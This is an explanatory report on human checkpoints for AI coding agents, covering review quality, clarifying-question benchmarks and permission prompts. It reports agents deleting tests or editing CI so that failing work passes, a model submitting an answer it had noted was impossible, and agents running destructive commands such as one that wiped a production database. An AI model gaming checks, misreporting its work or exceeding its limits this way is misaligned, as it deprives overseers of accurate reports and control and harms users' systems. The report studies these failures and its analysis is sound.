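# Human checkpoints in software development with AI coding agents, and how well people review the agents' work

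## What are the checkpoints between a coding agent and the code it changes?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a program's code, edits its files, runs commands and can submit the finished change with little step-by-step direction. People direct and check this work mostly at a few set points, when they approve a plan, answer a question, permit a command, read the finished change, or decide whether to add it to the team's shared code. Programmers already used the last two to check each other's work before agents existed.

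Use of AI agents has grown quickly. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of the 31,877 people who answered the question used AI agents at work (14% daily, 9% weekly and 8% less often). When Stack Overflow asked again in late April 2026, for *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% used agents, and 37% used them every day. Only 1,100 people took part in that survey, so the increase is more certain than its exact size. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that respondents to the annual survey select themselves, and that Stack Overflow reworded its question on AI use in 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% use coding agents, but this is a share of people who already use AI, so it isn't comparable with the 31% from 2025.

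In the April survey, 63% of these users rarely or never let an agent run fully on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from changing systems without approval.

### One change, from request to production

Suppose an online shop loses sales whenever its payment service fails to respond. A developer gives a coding agent a one-line instruction to retry failed payment requests. The shop's code is in a repository, which holds every file and the history of its changes. The agent works in a separate copy, called a branch, so its edits do not affect the running shop. It finds the code that sends payments, rewrites a few lines, adds a test and runs it.

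The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. The pull request has a description, space for discussion, and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Opening it starts continuous integration (CI), the automated tests and checks that run on each proposed change. A colleague reads the diff and approves it, and someone merges the change. Deployment then puts the merged code into production, on the machines that serve customers. Agents do less at this end of the process. According to Stack Overflow, 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas, while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

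The one-line instruction didn't say how to retry a payment without charging the customer twice. A payment request can fail in two ways that look identical to the shop. Either the request never arrived, or the payment service charged the card and its reply was lost. In the second case, sending the request again can charge the customer again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the shop attaches to the request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome without making a new charge. This works only if the retry carries the same key as the first attempt, because the payment service treats a request with a new key or no key as a new purchase.

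Here is the agent's diff, slightly simplified:

```
- return send_payment(order, key=order.payment_key)
+ try:
+     return send_payment(order, key=order.payment_key)
+ except RequestFailed:
+     return send_payment(order)
```

The last line omits the key. All the tests pass because the new test makes the first request fail before any money moves, then checks that the second succeeds. No test covers a charge that goes through but whose reply is lost. The description, "Adds a retry for failed payment requests", is accurate but does not mention the key.

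In this report, a judgment call is a choice the agent made where the instructions allowed more than one answer and the answers differ in consequences. Leaving out the key is a judgment call, though for most shops it would also be a bug. A payment service may store failures under a key as well as successes, and a retry with the same key would then return the old failure and lose the sale anyway. The right answer depends on how the service behaves and on whether the shop minds a lost sale more than a double charge, and the developer's instruction settled neither. A judgment call is flagged if the agent or a tool points the reviewer to it, and unflagged if it appears only as code in the diff, as this one does.

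In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, developer advocate Andrea Griffiths describes the wider class of such bugs as code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong". Her examples include a missing permission check on a path that no test reaches. She recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code. The agent's retry would meet this requirement, because the old code had no retry and would fail the new test. She also recommends tracing the most important path in the diff from input to output. This is more likely to expose the bug, provided the reviewer thinks to ask what happens when a reply goes missing.

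### Five places where a person can step in

| Place | What starts the pause | What the person sees | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A step in the workflow, before any editing | An outline of what the agent intends to do | A revised plan; no code exists yet |
| Agent's question | The agent | A question about the task, perhaps with options | Idle time, or a guess by the agent if nobody answers |
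| Action approval | A rule covering that type of action | One command, file access or network request | One blocked step; the agent finds another way or stops |
| Pull request review | Submission of the change | Description, diff and test results | Another round of edits and another reading |
| Merge gate | An attempt to merge | A list of conditions, met and unmet | A delay to finished work |

The second row differs in kind from the others. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a design paper on AI agents in regulated settings such as public offices, define a checkpoint as a pause at a predetermined step in a workflow, regardless of the quality of the agent's output or its confidence. The person may then approve, reject or correct the work. An escalation is a pause that the agent itself starts, for example because its confidence has dropped below a threshold or its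 inputs contradict each other. Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints where designers know in advance that a step needs oversight, and escalation where an agent's reliability is uneven and designers cannot predict which cases will need a person. They also warn that an agent that asks too often, or too vaguely, erodes its users' trust.

Action approval doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The pause is fixed in the sense that a rule triggers it regardless of the agent's confidence, but it happens only if the agent tries something the rule covers.

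The distinction matters when an agent makes a judgment call without flagging it. The agent will escalate the choice of idempotency key only if it recognizes that choice as an open question. If it wrote the retry without weighing the alternatives, it won't raise the question. A checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent recognizing the question, but it guarantees only that a person had the opportunity to look, and what that person can see varies a good deal between checkpoints.

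At the plan stage, the outline probably reads something like "wrap the payment call in a retry and add a test". If the plan were detailed enough to mention the key, a reviewer could correct it in one sentence. Rejecting a choice takes the least effort at this stage, but many choices this small arise only when the agent writes the line of code.

Answering a question would take almost as little effort, and developers say they want such questions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, a sample they did not intend to be representative. They found that 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The payment retry meets both conditions. When respondents stepped in on their own initiative,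 the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Action approval would show the developer a request to edit the payments file or to run the tests. Both are harmless, and the key appears in neither request. This checkpoint is meant for harm that doesn't show in the diff. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the resulting code, so even a reviewer who reads every line of the diff will miss it. Refusing an action delays a single step, while a mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse. Yet many respondents said they often approve some types of action without close review. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a person's approval does not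 make a deletion any easier to undo.

The pull request is the first checkpoint where a person is certain to be shown the line with the missing key argument. Rejecting the change now takes more effort than it would have earlier, because the agent has finished the work, the reviewer has to explain the objection, and someone has to read the new version. According to Griffiths, a reviewer may write a careful explanation and get no response, or the agent may reply but keep missing the point. She advises checking the history of a large pull request for earlier exchanges like these before putting time into it.

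The merge gate is a set of platform rules that block a merge until it meets certain conditions, such as an approval and passing tests. The retry meets them, so it can be merged. The gate checks only that somebody approved the change and that the tests passed; nobody reviews the code again at this point. It also depends on files that the agent may be able to edit. Griffiths warns that some agents, when their tests fail, delete the tests, skip a step or change the command so that it always reports success. She recommends that reviewers check changes to the CI configuration before they read any application code, and block the merge if those changes weaken it.

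### Code review before agents

Most of the burden in the payment example falls on the reviewer of the pull request, a role much older than coding agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, with assigned roles, checklists and meetings. Open-source projects later replaced the meetings with mailing lists, where contributors posted their changes and anyone could comment. GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request the common form of review. Teams also began to require builds and tests to pass before a human looked at a change, which left reviewers free to think about design.

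In a 2013 study of modern code review that Wu and colleagues cite, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. Kamalı and colleagues consider this still the main challenge, because reviewers often do not know why a change was made or how the surrounding system behaves.

A reviewer can ask a human author about a decision in the code. The developer who asked an agent for the payment retry never chose to leave the key out and may not know that the question came up. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. The same paper cites interviews and observations by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers faced with unfamiliar agent code sometimes took passing tests as evidence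 that it was correct. A reviewer who did that would approve the retry. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common attitude to AI output, at 48%, was to trust it when it is easy to verify. A reviewer can easily verify that the shop now retries failed payments, but verifying that no customer pays twice takes knowledge of the payment service that the diff does not contain.

### Four measures of review quality

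Whether review works is really several questions, and a team can do well on one and badly on another.

Review coverage is the share of changes that a person other than the author examined. Detection rate is the share of known problems in those changes that the reviewers found. Multiplying the two gives the share of all problems that review catches, assuming problems are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes. For example, if people examine 60 of every 100 changes and find half of the problems in them, review catches 30% of all problems. Requiring review of every change raises coverage to 100%, but review may catch few additional problems if hurried reviewers then find less in each change. Fagan's well-known result, that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began, is a detection rate, and it comes from trained teams working through checklists in meetings.

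Studies need to report false alarms, which are objections to correct code, alongside detection rates. A reviewer who rejected every payment change would catch every missing key but wouldn't separate good changes from bad ones. False alarms also lead the author to make needless edits. Experimenters can measure false alarms by mixing correct changes with faulty ones and counting how many correct ones reviewers reject.

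The remaining measure is whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy. Reviewers who say they are 90% sure that a change is safe should be right about nine times in ten. A reviewer who wrongly feels certain that she has understood the retry will approve the change instead of calling in a colleague from the payments team. Reviewers may well be overconfident. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. Those participants were writing code, though, and reviewers of a finished change may judge themselves differently.

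Detection is the hardest of the four to measure in ordinary work, since nobody has a full list of the problems in a live codebase. Researchers instead plant problems in code and see who finds them, or wait for faults to surface later. Judgment calls make detection even harder to measure, because an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed the problem. One reviewer might see that the key is missing, weigh a double charge against a lost sale, and approve the retry on purpose, while another might approve it without noticing anything. A study of these calls therefore has to find out what reviewers noticed as well as how they voted.

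## When do coding agents stop and ask?

When a coding agent reaches a gap in its instructions, it can ask someone or pick an answer and carry on. If it asks, a person makes the choice, or at least learns that there was one to make. Otherwise, the diff shows only the code that follows from the agent's answer, not the alternatives. The agent could still mention the choice in the pull request description, but only if it noticed that it was making one. So when an agent doesn't ask, the reviewer is likely to receive a judgment call that nobody has flagged, like the missing key in the payment retry.

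Even a small change involves dozens of choices, and a developer who had to make all of them might as well write the code. The agent therefore needs some way to decide which unspecified details are worth asking about.

### What a wrong guess costs

Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer catches it with probability d, and the team pays the cost of rework, R. With probability 1 − d the reviewer misses it, the team merges the change, and the mistake does harm H. On average, guessing costs

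p × (d × R + (1 − d) × H)

and the agent should ask when this exceeds the cost of interrupting a person.

As an invented example, suppose that one guess in five is wrong (p = 0.2), rework takes 1 hour, a merged mistake takes up 20 hours, and an interruption takes up 0.25 hours. If review catches 30% of such mistakes, guessing uses an average of 0.2 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20) = 2.86 hours, more than eleven times as long as asking. If review catches all of them, guessing uses only 0.2 hours on average, so the agent should proceed without asking.

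The case for asking therefore depends on how good review is. With these numbers, silent guessing takes less time than asking only when reviewers catch about 99% of wrong guesses. Even at the 80% that Fagan's inspections reached at their best, guessing would take 0.96 hours. A team that lets its agents guess because "review will catch it" is relying on a catch rate, d, that it has probably never measured. Review quality stops mattering only when a mistake takes no more time to deal with after the merge than before it, since H then equals R and d drops out of the formula. A badly worded log message may meet that condition, but a double charge doesn't.

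The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. The rule assumes that the person knows the answer, that an answer is worth the same whenever it arrives, and that the agent can estimate p. The last assumption is probably the weakest, because an agent that doesn't see a gap in effect sets p to zero and won't ask, however large H is.

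### Do agents notice what is missing?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents ask for help when information they need is hidden. They started with 300 tasks that had complete instructions. Half involved changing real codebases and half involved writing SQL database queries. Human annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% were missing values, such as what a parser should return when it fails. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, such as handling part of a version number "appropriately" when the code could reasonably strip it, normalize it or pass it on. The remaining 22% were contradictions. In one, a line of the specification required referral links to keep their attribution data, while another required the links to be sanitized.

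The agents could use a tool to ask a human questions, with a language model playing the human. If a question targeted one of the blockers, the tool returned the answer. Otherwise it returned "irrelevant question". Very broad questions counted as irrelevant, and no question could resolve more than one blocker.

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it about 90% of the time when given all the answers. They also removed any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080. In the terms of the rule, p is close to 1 for every blocker. Gaps in ordinary work are often easier to guess, so HiL-Bench shows how agents behave when they have to ask but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

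Many of the gaps become visible only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it had full access to the database and its documentation, and 11% when it could only read the task and ask questions. Questions asked before work begins would miss most of these gaps, and so would a plan that the agent wrote from the task description alone.

To score the asking itself, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

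Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks three questions, two of them useful, and resolves two blockers has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.5 and an Ask-F1 of 0.57. An agent that asks 20 questions and resolves all four blockers has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an Ask-F1 of 0.33. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent cannot raise its score by asking many questions indiscriminately.

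But the agent with the better score will fail the task, because passing a HiL-Bench task requires resolving every blocker. The other agent would also use less time, based on the estimates in the payment example. Its 20 questions would take 5 hours, at 15 minutes each. Guessing on two blockers, when the guesses are almost certain to be wrong, would lose about 28.6 hours if review catches 30% of mistakes. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, however serious a mistake would be. It is a reasonable measure of how well an agent targets its questions, but it doesn't show whether the agent asks enough of them for the task.

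The results below show the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. Trinh and colleagues added the last two models later and don't report a full-information score for them.

| Model | Code tasks solved with all information | Code tasks solved when it had to ask | Precision (code) | Recall (code) | Ask-F1 (code) | SQL tasks solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 (SQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
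| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% | 5% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% | 17% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% | 35% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% | 39% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 15% | 27% | 35% | 31% | 39% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 32% | 43% | 55% | 48% | 27% | 59% |

Most of the models failed when they had to find out what information was missing, although they could do the work when they had it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is harder in coding tasks because models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they always have a plausible default. GPT-5.4 completed 1% of code tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 32%, so these numbers go out of date quickly, and all of these models now have successors. Even so, GPT-5.5 left 45% of the blockers in code tasks unresolved.

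### Three ways of failing to ask

An agent may guess wrong because it didn't notice that information was missing, or because it noticed and went ahead without asking. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and the mix of failures differed across the three model families.

The GPT models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief. In the SQL tasks, this accounted for 76–89% of their reasoning failures, and the option to ask changed little because they so rarely detected that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. In another, it wrote a query using a column that, according to its documentation, did not exist in the production database.

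Claude Opus 4.6 was better than other models at noticing problems, but often did nothing useful about them. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the others, and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. In SQL runs where the agent could ask questions, the judge attributed 20 failures to a wrong goal or invented information. In 8 of those, the agent had reason to know that its answer was wrong. Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can detect a gap without acting on it.

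Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many poorly targeted questions in the SQL tasks, 6.6 per task, and 36% of them addressed a blocker. The answers helped it proceed. Once it could ask, the share of its tool-use failures in which it never took the decisive step fell from 56% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures came from taking that step with the wrong parameters. The answers brought no such change in code tasks.

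When an agent's reasoning log records a doubt, a tool could copy it into the pull request description to flag the judgment call for the reviewer. But an agent that doesn't doubt a wrong belief probably won't mention it when asked to list its uncertainties.

Training can make agents better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model, by reinforcement learning on 120 tasks of one kind. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task it also earned the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a question is therefore worth asking if its chance of hitting a new one is above about 15%. On 30 held-out tasks, the model's precision, recall and share of solved tasks all rose. A model trained only on SQL tasks also asked better questions in code tasks,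 and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill at detecting uncertainty. The transfer supports this, but both sets of tasks came from the same annotation process and used the same simulated human, so part of what transferred may be an ability to spot planted gaps. The reward also doesn't account for the harm of a wrong guess, so a model trained this way would ask about a payment as readily as about a log message.

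### Which gaps prompt a question?

Agents seem to ask least about unclear or missing details when the work can look finished without them. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, which range from repairing software to drafting meeting invitations. One version is complete. Each of the other six leaves the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that feed a model its context and carry out its tool calls. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

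| What the instructions lack | Runs with a question | Work completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
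| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent often stalls if its instructions leave out the goal, and somebody will notice that. Without the constraints, it asks in about one run in twenty and finishes as often as it does with full instructions. The work it hands over looks complete, but the agent had broken a rule in every one of these completed runs.

The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation because the agents had no way of knowing the rule. In the full version of a scheduling task, the instructions forbid opening certain protected profiles. The version with missing constraints drops that prohibition and encourages the agent to use any readiness material that appears useful, so a careful human assistant might well open the profile too. The result does show that an agent has almost nothing to ask about when a constraint is unstated. The rule against charging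 a customer twice is such a constraint if nobody has written it down.

The agents in these runs got no reply to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. The second gain is small because agents asked in so few of those runs. The method favors a higher estimate because it assumes a full answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

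The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode with approvals switched off, which may have discouraged questions. A team that wants more questions can therefore try a different tool or different settings before waiting for a better model.

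### When does an answer still help?

An answer can also come too late. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. In their model, an answer at time t is worth at most 1 − C(t) times what it would have been worth at the start, where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. They reason that nobody can undo the actions already taken. The maximum value of an answer should fall quickly when the agent misunderstands the goal, because that affects nearly everything it does, whereas a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

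To test this, the researchers took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it at fixed points in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs. Of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas has short tasks with office and data tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real codebases. The figures are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

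| Benchmark and missing information | Told at 10% of the work | At 50% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas the prediction holds up well. An answer about the goal loses most of its value after the first tenth of the work, while an answer about an input keeps some value until about halfway. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gulati and colleagues' own figures show that even an answer 90% of the way through the work is better than none, whether it concerns a goal, an input or a constraint. This contradicts their stronger conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. One likely reason is that an agent working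 on a branch can undo its edits, while their model assumes it can't. Each of these results is based on only 21 to 31 combinations of task and AI model, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Agents waste more steps when an answer comes late. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of wasted steps rose from 0.7 when the answer came early to 10.4 when it came near the end. Coding agents should ask about the goal at once and about everything else as soon as they find that information is missing, even if that is late in the task. A question just before the pull request opens can still keep an unflagged judgment call from reaching the reviewer.

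When the choice to ask was left to the models, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude, it completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. Gulati and colleagues suspect that the quality of the questions matters more than their number, though the two models differ in many other ways.

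### Which questions can people answer?

A question is wasted if the person can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked for features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They had GPT-5 remove information from GitHub bug reports and feature requests, then let models ask questions about the shortened versions. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer.

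The questions people can answer tend to be requests for something they can see, copy or run, such as a stack trace, their Python version or the output of a test. They can also supply a ten-line script that shows the fault more easily than a description of their entire architecture. They generally can't say what the middleware execution order is, which Python version would be optimal or what a refactoring would do.

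Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that does nothing but ask questions before a separate coding agent starts work. The training rewarded questions that the report had not already answered, that were specific to the report, that a user could answer, and that sought the kinds of information most closely tied to success, above all error messages. They compared it with larger models on 250 shortened reports:

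| Who asks | Questions per report | Reports resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 performed about equally well, differing by three reports out of 250, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. For one report about stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked the user to work out whether the spaces came from the intermediate file or from the typesetting program's own spacing, while CLARITI asked for a screenshot of the correct and incorrect output. For another report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer, and CLARITI asked none.

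When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Unanswerable questions therefore seem to take up the user's time for almost no benefit, and even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time. To account for this, the rule for asking can multiply the hours lost to guessing by the chance that a question gets a useful answer. With the earlier numbers, guessing loses 2.86 hours if reviewers catch 30% of mistakes. At a 37% chance of a useful answer, a question is then worth about 1.06 hours, so the agent should still ask. If reviewers catch 90%, guessing loses 0.58 hours and a question is worth only 0.21, so the agent should guess.

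The users in this study were simulated too, and the full bug report only approximates what a real person knows. The questions were also about facts of the bug. Whether losing a sale is worse for a shop than charging a customer twice is a decision that the right person could make in a moment, but no bug report would contain it. An answerability test based on written reports would probably mark such a question as unanswerable, and the model would learn not to ask it.

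### How often do agents ask in real work?

Coding agents rarely ask clarifying questions in everyday use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that records sessions with coding agents. Entire saves the prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls on a separate branch of the repository and links them to the code the developer finally commits. The researchers find public GitHub repositories with these records, download them, and remove personal data and passwords. By September 2026, they had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 prompts.

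Claude Code, which was used in about 69% of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in roughly 3% of turns. A turn is everything between a user's prompt and the agent's final response. The share hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote, but it varied more with the type of request. Across the dataset, agents asked for clarification in 6.8% of turns in which the user wanted code written, restructured or connected, and in 2.7% of turns in which the user wanted an explanation or tests.

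Many prompts leave nothing to clarify, and the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, so a 3% rate of asking isn't necessarily a fault. It looks low because users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back against its work on 50.2% of prompts. A question might have prevented some of the pushback, such as corrections like "you changed the wrong file". But the category also includes reports of broken code and users who changed their minds, which no question would have prevented. A language model applied the labels, and it agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback in 79% of test cases. The share of avoidable corrections is therefore unknown, though it could be well below half of prompts and still far exceed 3%.

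The sample is biased because it consists of early adopters who work in public, 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and the logs exclude sessions whose output the developer abandoned. When a user interrupted a turn, the agent's last action was the step from planning to editing in 14.7% of cases, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all actions. Some users evidently read the plan and stop the agent at that point.

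### What developers want

Developers want agents to ask some questions, at predictable moments. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up. Their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the result fits two other studies. In a 48-person study by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Hedwig*, 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most respondents wanted the agent to pause over ambiguous instructions.

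Questions are less disruptive at milestones, because the developer expects to be interrupted then and the agent can ask several at once. Unless a question concerns the goal itself, it can wait for the next milestone, provided the agent records it and keeps the code easy to change.

Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built after the survey, learns when to check in from each developer's past responses. Every time the developer approves or rejects an action, a small statistical model updates its estimate of whether similar actions can go ahead without a check-in. The model uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code depends on it and whether it touches security. Hedwig carries out high-scoring actions silently, carries out middle-scoring ones but lists them in a summary, and stops when an action scores low.

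Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 file edits in total. For an imaginary cautious developer, a language model judged that four of the edits needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped six times, including at all four of those edits. Claude Code was given written instructions to ask before changing any function's signature, the part that other code relies on when calling the function. It stopped twice but made two signature changes without asking, which suggests that a written instruction isn't enough to make an agent ask. For an imaginary permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Claude Code never stopped and Hedwig stopped four times. This was a single run with made-up approval histories, so it illustrates a trade-off between missing needed check-ins and adding unnecessary ones, but can't show which tool is better.

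Hedwig's check-ins depend on the type of change, so they can alert a person to a choice the agent did not identify. Five approvals on a file make Hedwig less likely to stop there again, which is a weakness because approvals are good evidence only if the developer read the changes. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes and could in principle give less weight to hasty approvals, but Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested Hedwig with real users.

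## Do developers read what they approve while an agent is working?

Tools that ask for approval, including Hedwig, rely on the developer to read each request. Most requests concern a single action, such as one shell command. Few developers review these actions later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

### How a permission prompt works

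The harness checks an agent's tool call, such as a command with its arguments, against its permission rules before carrying it out. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to *Permission modes* in the product's documentation. The developer can then allow or refuse the action, and some prompts include an option to skip future prompts for similar actions.

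OpenAI's agent Codex asks for approval less often because it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit one set folder and run local commands. It needs approval only to act outside it. In a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

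### Harm that code review cannot see

Code review can't replace these prompts, because some harmful actions leave no trace in the diff. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository, a second uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database.

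In February 2026, the engineer behind an online course platform lost its database this way, as alexeyondata recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile gave it an archive with the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which put the production system back on Terraform's list, and then said it would run `terraform destroy`. This sounded logical to him because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework and its backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy he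 couldn't see.

According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the developer had turned off permission prompts but did approve the destroy command. A prompt might not have helped much, because `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state file lists a few duplicate resources or a business's entire infrastructure.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of damage by agents partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involve both). The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

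### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either number, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who still sees prompts. It attributes the high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

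The approval rate alone doesn't show whether developers read what they approve. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A developer who refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless requests she doesn't want, approves 97%. So does a developer who refuses 30 at random, but he will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. Dangerous requests may well be this rare. In OpenAI's snapshot, a second AI agent judged the 720 requests in the user's place and approved 713, or 99%. A person who read every request carefully might have approved nearly as many.

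Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed all commands beginning with "python". People who choose these settings may still read the prompts they get, though.

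### A planted dangerous command

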